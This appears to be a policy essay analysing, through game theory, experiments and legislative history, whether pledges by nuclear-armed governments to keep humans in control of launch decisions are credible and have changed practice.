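Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can send costly signals. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, and they bear that cost whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging matters so that they will suffer only if they back down, usually because voters or other domestic audiences will punish them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying a distinction that other scholars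 had often muddled, between signalling, which reveals what a government already intends, and commitment, which changes what it will later find worth doing.

A government could support a pledge of human control by sinking costs, which means spending money up front, for example on more submarines and better-protected command posts. These give leaders more time to decide, and a government that planned to leave retaliation to a machine would have less use for them. The signal is imperfect because armed forces want such things anyway. Tying hands, which means making a pledge that would be damaging to break, requires less spending at the start. *Decoding Intentions*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats pledges about AI as credible signals when governments will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for breaking them. The pledges made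 since 2022 set no penalty for breaking them, so any penalty would have to come from somewhere else.

Leaders can also commit themselves in the opposite direction, by delegating a launch to a computer. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this makes a nuclear threat more believable, because a computer does not weigh the consequences of carrying it out unless someone has programmed it to. A government that pledges human control gives up this way of making threats, which is some sacrifice if it might have wanted to use it.

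### Three games

In each of three games, two nuclear-armed governments decide, without seeing each other's choice, whether to keep humans in charge of launches or automate them. Each government gets a payoff of 4 if both keep humans in charge and 2 if both automate, with higher payoffs being better. The games differ only in the payoffs when one government automates alone.

| Game | Both keep humans | You keep humans, rival automates | You automate, rival keeps humans | Both automate |
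|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fear | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Temptation | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In the backfire game, automation mainly endangers the country that adopts it, for example because the machine might start a war by mistake. Each government does better by keeping humans in charge, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 1 if the rival also keeps them, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival automates. The pledge changes nothing, because both governments would have kept humans in charge without it.

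In the fear game, neither government wants to automate alone, but each is badly exposed if only its rival does. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps humans in charge. The average payoff is 4*p* for keeping humans in charge and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for automating. Keeping humans in charge is therefore at least as good only if *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at one half will automate, even though it would prefer that nobody did. If a promise raises its estimate to three quarters, it will keep humans in charge, so a pledge can prevent automation if the rival believes it.

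In the temptation game, a government does better by automating whatever its rival does, by 1 if the rival keeps humans in charge and by 2 if it automates. Even a government that completely believed its rival's pledge would automate, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Both governments therefore automate and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping humans in charge. This is the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the US commission that argued for a pledge in 2021 assumed something closer to the fear game.

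The real payoffs are unknown and may differ between two rivals. A government with many submarines that could survive a first strike may see only danger in automation, while one that fears losing its leaders in such a strike may see a large gain.

### Would a dishonest government make the same promise?

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a problem that applies to the fear game. A government that secretly intends to automate gets 3 if its rival keeps humans in charge but only 2 if the rival automates too. It therefore wants the rival to keep humans in charge, just as an honest government does, and will make the same promise. The rival should know this and ignore the promise. Aumann wrote that an agreement in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do".

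Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker will want to keep it once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the fear game, a promise to keep humans in charge is self-committing, because a government that expects its rival to keep humans in charge does best by doing the same. As Aumann argued, however, it is not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accept his argument but suspect that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring both sides to the better outcome.

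Farrell had earlier argued that whether such a promise matters depends on timing. If a government has already chosen to automate when it speaks, its promise is not credible, for the reason Aumann gave. If it speaks before choosing, it may expect the rival to believe the promise, in which case its best choice is to keep it. Schlag and Vida (2015) draw a similar distinction in their theory of credible communication, modeling talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions.

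*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested the argument on students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs, with a new random partner each time, and one student in each pair could tick a form saying which move they intended to make. One version of the game has the same threshold of 2/3 as the fear game. When students could send a message, both made the cooperative move 84% of the time, compared with 21% without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept the promise. The students were willing to lie when it benefited them, which makes their honesty in the other game more impressive.

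Charness also had some senders choose their move before writing the message. In one game, 88% of pairs reached the better outcome when the message came first, but only 38% did when the move came first. On his strictest statistical test, this result was not significantly different from play without any messages, though there was some evidence from other tests that the messages still helped a little. Several pledges of human control describe existing policy, so they resemble messages written after the move. A government that had already automated part of its launch system in secret could use the same words.

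An experiment in Manchester was less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions at the same time, on computers. In a game open to Aumann's objection, both players promised to aim for the better outcome 130 times but reached it 32 times, or 25%. In a game with slightly different payoffs, where a player who intended to play safe did not care what the other did, pairs kept 93% of these agreements.

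Charness later ran an experiment with the Manchester payoffs in which only one side sent a written message, and 84% of his pairs reached the better outcome. He could not say for certain why the results differed. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, handwritten promises may carry more weight than computer messages, and the two groups of students may have had different expectations of how their partners would behave. If the number of speakers explains the difference, that counts slightly against joint statements such as the one at Lima. But presidents also talk for much longer than the students could. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (2020), a theoretical paper, models players who can send as many messages as they like and finds conditions in which they settle on the better outcome. In other models, even slight misperceptions between states can prevent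 cooperation, and talking beforehand often fails to restore it.

All this evidence comes from theory or from students playing games for about ten dollars. Governments know much more about each other than paired strangers do, and a mistake would do them far more harm. The higher stakes could make them more suspicious of a promise or more anxious to keep one.

### When governments don't know whom they are dealing with

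Unlike in the three games, the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) do not know what their rivals stand to gain. Each decides whether to build a new weapon and knows only its own cost of building it. Almost all would prefer that neither side built one, but a few would build one whatever the other side did, and fear of those few can be enough to start an arms race.

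A made-up example shows how the fear spreads. Suppose the cost of the weapon is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, a government without it loses 10 if its rival has it, and a government that has it alone gains 0.5 before paying the cost. About 6% of governments have costs below 0.5 and will always build. Governments with slightly higher costs then build for protection, which raises the share to about 14%. This frightens others, and the share rises to 22%, 33%, 45% and eventually 100%, even though few governments wanted the weapon.

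In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. If governments determined to arm are rare enough, this talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. The determined governments call themselves doves so that their rivals will hold back, and most ordinary governments truthfully do the same. The governments that call themselves hawks fall between these two groups. They care most about matching the rival's choice, so they accept more arms races in return for knowing what the rival will do. Once they have identified themselves, the remaining governments are mostly peaceful and can trust each other.

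Some doves still get cheated, as in Baliga and Sjöström's example of the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without intending to respect it. Their model also implies that a promise is informative only because some governments decline to make it. All five powers have now affirmed human control in some form, so merely having made a pledge no longer distinguishes them.

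In their model, talk has no effect if both sides are known to gain from arming, as in the temptation game. They add that talk cannot solve a problem caused by an unreliable warning system. This limit is important here because two governments that trusted each other's pledges could still act on a false alarm.

Uncertainty also gives governments a reason to be vague. Farrell and Rabin explain Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 result that when a speaker wants to exaggerate a little but not a lot, listeners can't trust precise claims, but rough ones can be honest. Suppose outsiders rate human control from 0 to 100, consider every rating equally likely, and face a government that wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. It wants to go no higher, perhaps because a rival that believed humans had complete control might think that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation.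 If the government announces 62, listeners will subtract 10, so it will add another 10, and this will continue until listeners can learn nothing from the number.

Suppose the government can say only "partly automated", which listeners take to mean 0 to 30, or "under human control", which they take to mean 30 to 100. They will believe 15 on average after the first claim and 65 after the second. A government whose true figure is 20 wants them to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it admits to partial automation. A government at 40 wants them to believe 50, so it claims human control. Both claims are honest, but a government that wants to exaggerate by 10 points can make no more than two distinct honest claims. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, listeners could believe nothing it said.

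Washington and Beijing may therefore have kept the Lima sentence vague because each could believe only so much from the other, as well as to avoid commitment. But none of the five powers has chosen the less flattering description for its launch decisions. Either they all keep people in charge, or the temptation to exaggerate is so strong that we can learn little from the claim.

### What would a penalty have to be?

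In the temptation game, a promise alone fails, but a penalty for breaking it can work. Breaking the promise is not worthwhile if the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. Against a rival that keeps humans in charge, the gain from automating is 5 − 4 = 1. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty has to be above 10, which is more than twice the 5-point difference between the best and worst results in the game.

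| Chance of exposure | Cost needed if the rival keeps humans in charge (gain of 1) | Cost needed if the rival automates (gain of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 100 | Above 200 |
| 10% | Above 10 | Above 20 |
| 50% | Above 2 | Above 4 |

Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, so the top rows are probably more realistic than the bottom one. Better detection and harsher penalties can substitute for each other, but detection requires openness, and CSET notes that using transparency as a signal conflicts with security.

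A penalty too small to force compliance can still make a promise worth believing. If the expected penalty (its probability multiplied by its size) is 1.5, automating against a human-controlled rival brings 3.5, which is less than the 4 from keeping humans in charge. Automating against an automated rival brings 0.5, which is still more than the 0 from keeping humans in charge. The temptation game then becomes a version of the fear game, in which keeping humans in charge is the better choice if the chance that the rival does so is above one half. A pledge can help by raising the estimate of that chance.

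The rival could impose the penalty itself by automating in response. Suppose the governments face this choice every year, and one of them is tempted to automate for a year. If its rival finds out and automates too, the cheat gets 2 a year instead of the 4 it would have got from mutual restraint, so its total loss exceeds 10 only if this lasts more than five years. The threat is believable because automating is also the rival's best reply. But carrying it out would leave both countries with automated launch systems, which the pledge was meant to prevent.

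### Law, officials and reputation

Domestic law can make a broken pledge more likely to be exposed and the exposure more damaging, though Congress has passed only a statement of policy. Even without a binding statute, a leader's public promise can affect a bureaucracy. Officials can write it into the requirements for new equipment, and a lawyer or officer who objects to a plan can quote it. Since the Lima meeting, a Chinese planner who proposed automated launch would be contradicting Xi.

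A promise also gives insiders a reason to speak out. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With 10 such people the chance of exposure is about 10%, and with 50 it is about 40%. In the temptation game, that increase would lower the penalty needed to deter a breach from a little over 10 to about 2.5. But real insiders don't act independently, since they share loyalties and fear the same punishments, and a government can keep the group small.

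The historian Marc Trachtenberg has challenged Fearon's idea that domestic audiences punish leaders who back down. He examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that fear of such punishment had been decisive. The idea may apply even less to human control of nuclear weapons, because voters rarely follow the subject and would seldom learn of a breach. The threat of punishment is also weaker in Russia and China, where voters cannot remove their leaders, although elite rivals might use a broken promise against them.

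Concern for their reputation abroad could also restrain governments. If a state were caught lying about its launch system, others might doubt its word on missile tests or trade. Scholars disagree about how far a reputation in one area carries over to another. Daryl Press, an American political scientist who studied crises from the 1930s to the 1960s, argued that leaders judged threats by the other side's current power and interests, not by whether it had kept its word before. Threats differ from promises of restraint, but a recent example also suggests caution about how much reputation matters. Putin's nuclear threats in 2022 did not stop Trump and Xi from issuing a new declaration with him in 2026.

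### Norms and the nuclear taboo

Promises may also matter by gradually changing what officials consider acceptable. In 1998, the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, or shared expectation about proper conduct, can develop. Committed people first persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others follow, partly because they want to be seen as respectable. Eventually officials take the norm for granted and stop weighing whether to follow it. On this account, an easily made promise can have effects that its author did not intend, because later officials grow up with it.

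Shanahan sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Such a consensus fits the earlier stages of Finnemore and Sikkink's account, but it does not show that officials in nuclear command would refuse to consider automation if it offered an advantage.

The closest precedent is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone cannot explain it, because the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. She argued that protest movements and non-nuclear governments helped create a growing belief among American leaders that using the weapons would be wrong. If she is right, decades of non-binding speeches and resolutions helped restrain those leaders.

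Critics doubt that the restraint is so strong. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition, which leaders respect partly to protect their country's reputation and could abandon under enough pressure. Others think that nuclear weapons were simply of little military use in the wars concerned. Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested American opinion in 2013 with invented news stories about a strike on a terrorist target. Support for a nuclear strike rose considerably when respondents read that it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Most respondents seemed to be comparing results rather than obeying a prohibition. However, the experiment tested the public, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders.

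Everyone would know if a state had exploded a nuclear weapon in war, so each year of non-use adds to a visible record that supports the nuclear taboo. A norm of human control would lack this advantage, because a state could abandon it without anyone outside noticing. The norm would have to work mainly by influencing the officers and engineers who would build and run an automated system, and in their case it matters less whether a foreign rival could detect a violation.

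The taboo could also weaken this second norm. The War on the Rocks article argues that the stigma against using nuclear weapons makes nuclear threats less believable, because opponents expect leaders to avoid the political and social consequences. The more leaders are thought to share the taboo, the more a leader who wants to make such a threat could gain from a machine that the taboo does not restrain.

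## Have the pledges changed what governments do?

There is little public evidence that any government runs its nuclear forces differently because of a pledge of human control. Most of the visible effects are in the United States, where officials and legislators have turned the 2022 promise into an instruction to government agencies, a statute and several proposals for a ban. These texts bear more directly on conduct than the pledges do, because they address the people who would build and run an automated system.

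### What Section 1638 requires

Congress passed Section 1638 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives the full text, which has two short parts.

The first part gives the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress thought careful use of AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks and strategic communications. It also expected AI to make planning more efficient, reducing the risk of collateral damage, and to improve computer models of how warheads work. It added that "particular care must be taken" so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

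The second part states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This applies to how weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

The section does not require anyone to do anything specific. American drafters normally write "shall" to impose a duty and "should" to give advice, and courts rarely enforce a bare statement of policy. The section names no responsible official, sets no deadline, requires no report or certification, and has no penalty. It also leaves "compromise" undefined, so an official who wanted AI to check whether a launch order was genuine could argue that the software made the check more reliable.

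Legislators have taken much firmer measures on smaller matters. The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would withhold 15% of the Air Force secretary's travel funds until the Air Force delivers a plan for maintaining its Minuteman III missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026).

There is no sign that Congress has amended Section 1638. The next year's act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*), contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, pick out five as especially important, none of them about nuclear command. Two of the five might still affect it. One orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a warning program used by only a few officers could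 go unassessed. The other requires a committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on subjects that include guardrails for human decision-making. At the end of June 2026 there was no public indication that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

### How Congress arrived at the wording

The statute began as an unsuccessful 2023 proposal to ban federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches. Its sponsors were three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck.

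The House Armed Services Committee took a softer approach the following year. Its version of the fiscal 2025 bill declared it US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions, and the committee approved the whole bill 57 to 1, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2024). The House passed its bill in June 2024. Negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise on 7 December, according to Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024), and it became law on 23 December.

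By then "human in the loop" had become "positive human actions". The new phrase is stricter about execution but does not specify who makes the critical decisions. It is unclear why the negotiators made the change.

The section assumes that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and protects only the principle that people carry out that decision. Some accounts credit it with more than that. Encode, an advocacy group that worked on the text with both armed services committees, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the law keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the law as directing that nuclear weapons stay under meaningful human control.

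The House committee approved its version of the policy more than five months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, so their agreement there cannot be its origin, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the policy as one they had agreed on. The Lima statement also does not cover carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The House committee's phrase "human in the loop" is much closer to the wording of the Pentagon's 2022 posture review.

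### From a policy statement towards a ban

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea of a ban. Its bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the military from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Like the Lima sentence, the ban is narrow. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting.

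The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, since three of the nine opponents, Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, had introduced their own bills to regulate military AI.

Senator Adam Schiff proposed a wider rule in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which borrows from the 2022 promise. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, the bill would ban any use of AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of removing a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "outcome" would extend the ban to a gradual loss of control that nobody intended. The bill would also require regular reports to Congress, protect whistleblowers, and make the Pentagon find and correct systems that break the rules.

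| Date | Text | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Markey and Lieu's bill | Ban federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches | Not passed |
| June 2024 | House committee's fiscal 2025 bill | Declare a policy of keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions | Replaced in negotiation |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 | State that AI should not compromise human action in executing the president's decisions | Law |
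| June 2026 | HALO Act | Ban AI from removing humans from actions critical to informing and executing those decisions | Introduced |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill | Ban AI from the decision to launch or detonate | Awaiting agreement with the House |

According to Liang, the House bill is less specific and would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that House legislators also want guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. Those guidelines would cover the stages before a decision, which the Senate ban would not, but they are not specific to nuclear weapons.

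By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. The ban on automated launch could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to it.

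### The Pentagon and Strategic Command

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that barred national security agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This turned a promise the administration had made to other governments into an order to its own officials, and it is the strongest known case of a pledge entering American policy. The memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 may have replaced this order. Liang reports that the memorandum requires the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

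Strategic Command has continued to adopt AI. Kimball quotes its commander, Anthony Cotton, as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Cotton also said publicly that year that humans must keep making the decisions. In March 2026 his successor described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", because they help it analyse and interpret vast streams of data.

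None of this breaks the American promise, which never ruled out software for analysis, but it suggests that the promise has not slowed the work. It is harder to tell whether the promise has changed how the work is done, because Strategic Command does not publish details such as how many people check a program's output.

The Pentagon's general rules on buying AI have moved towards fewer restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In a strategy memo that day, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a system does what its makers intend). When the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Liang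 calls coercive action against it.

These rules are not about nuclear command, but they make the law more important, because if a supplier cannot object to a lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy can prevent an unwise use. Section 1638 probably does not make anything unlawful, but the Senate committee's ban would.

Budgets are weaker evidence of the pledges' effect, because a government can buy more weapons without breaking a promise about who decides to use them. Congress added more than $2 billion to Trump's request for nuclear modernisation and missile defence in fiscal 2026, and the Senate committee would authorise two new shorter-range nuclear weapons. The committee also wants the Pentagon to give a briefing on its efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China. Legislators could ask about human control if that briefing takes place.

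### Britain, France, China and Russia

British ministers have used the promise mainly to answer questions, and have not publicly described a system that it led them to change.

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. Like the American spending, this is compatible with the promise, and outsiders can learn nothing from it about how France handles a warning.

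China seems to be preparing to launch on warning, which would make human control harder. But its nuclear build-up started before the Lima pledge, so it is not a reaction to it. The build-up suggests only that the pledge did not lead Beijing to choose a slower posture.

Russia's missile commander, Sergei Karakaev, rejected automating the decision to use nuclear weapons more than a year before Russia made its pledge, so that policy did not depend on it. Russia has not announced any change to its Perimeter system since the pledge.

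Outsiders have no description of how any of the four countries' systems worked before the pledges, so they would have nothing to compare a later description with. They therefore cannot infer from the governments' silence that nothing changed.

### The case that the pledges changed nothing

Sceptics point out that no state is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Jake Sullivan made the same point when he announced the Lima statement. Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* reports that senior American military leaders responded to the 2023 bills by saying they already followed the principle. The advisers it quotes worked for Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and not the nuclear forces, but the posture review describes the same practice for nuclear weapons.

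The Western powers and Russia presented their pledges as existing practice, so keeping them for decades would not show that the pledges had any effect.

Governments have also done little to build on the pledges, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks on doing so. Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Its examples include Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defence and the Pentagon's interest in limited nuclear options. If the pledges had changed how governments think about nuclear risk, sceptics would expect to see some sign of it in these choices.

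The claim about plans is the weak point in this argument. Outsiders know what officials said they intended but not what every office proposed, and a government has an obvious reason to deny that it ever considered automation. The argument also doesn't cover the future. Automated launch may have few supporters now because the technology is unreliable, and that could change.

### The case that the pledges matter

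Defenders argue that a promise made when it is easy to keep can hold when keeping it becomes difficult. Their best evidence is that the American promise outlasted the Biden administration, which made it. Trump discarded much of Biden's AI policy, but his officials repeated the promise. By 2026 their wording was shorter and kept the principle without the full commitment.

The principle has also spread, from three governments in 2022 to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states by 2026. This suggests the promise has become respectable, but not that the later adopters changed any practice, and most of them described what they already did.

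A more practical argument is that a public promise gives people inside a government something to cite. The legislative record offers some support for this. The phrase about actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions appeared in the joint paper and the posture review of 2022, then in the order of October 2024, and again in Schiff's bill. Each drafter could present the restriction as existing American policy, which makes it harder to oppose. The proposed ban also got further in 2026 than in 2023, and a Republican majority accepted it.

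Other things could explain that progress. Liang attributes the wave of bills to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, and AI had improved greatly since 2023. Markey and his colleagues also wanted a ban before most states had made a pledge. The pledge probably gave legislators language for their bills more than a reason to propose them. There is no public case of an official citing the pledge to defeat a proposal for automation.

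### Would anyone punish a breach?

Experiments on broken promises offer some guidance, though the best-known ones concern threats. In 2007 Michael Tomz, an American political scientist, published survey experiments in which more than 1,000 US adults read about a foreign invasion. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out from the start. People can therefore disapprove of inconsistency itself, apart from the resulting policy. But the president in these experiments backed down in public, and a government that automated a launch system would hide it.

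Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz's experiment with British MPs and members of the public is closer in subject because it involved an automated nuclear threat. But it measured how people react to a rival's threat, not whether they would punish their own government for breaking its word.

An experiment could test whether breaking a pledge adds to public disapproval. Researchers would tell every participant that the government had let software approve nuclear warnings, and tell a randomly chosen half that it had earlier promised not to. If 70% of those not told of the promise disapproved, and 78% of those told of it did, the pledge would account for eight points. The rest would be dislike of automation, which a government would face without any pledge. Researchers could run the same test on officers and legislators, whose reactions matter more because they might learn of a breach first.

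### What evidence would settle the question?

The fact that no machine decides on nuclear use today would be expected whether or not the pledges had any effect, so it is not evidence either way. A document showing that an official rejected a proposal because of the pledge would refute the claim that the pledges changed nothing. One may eventually appear in the archives, but governments keep papers on nuclear command secret for decades, so the lack of one so far proves little.

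Evidence could appear sooner in procurement papers. If a Pentagon contract for warning software required people to approve each result and cited the pledge as the reason, that would show the pledge had affected a real system. The evidence would be stronger if the requirement added an expense, such as a second team of analysts.

Comparing similar systems would also help. The same satellites warn of conventional and nuclear missiles, but the 2022 promise applies only where nuclear decisions are involved. If the promise restrains the Pentagon, nuclear warning should be automated more slowly than conventional warning, and the gap should have widened after 2022. A gap that was just as wide before then would reflect ordinary caution about nuclear weapons. The shorter American wording of 2026 allows a second test. If officials now start to automate steps that the dropped phrase "all actions critical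 to" had covered, the old wording was holding them back.

The Pentagon's response to the Senate committee's ban may be the earliest evidence of whether the pledges have changed what governments do. Officials should find the ban easy to accept if they don't intend to do what it prohibits. If they fight it, they may want to keep the option, or they may object to Congress legislating on nuclear command at all. They would have to give their reason when they argued against it.
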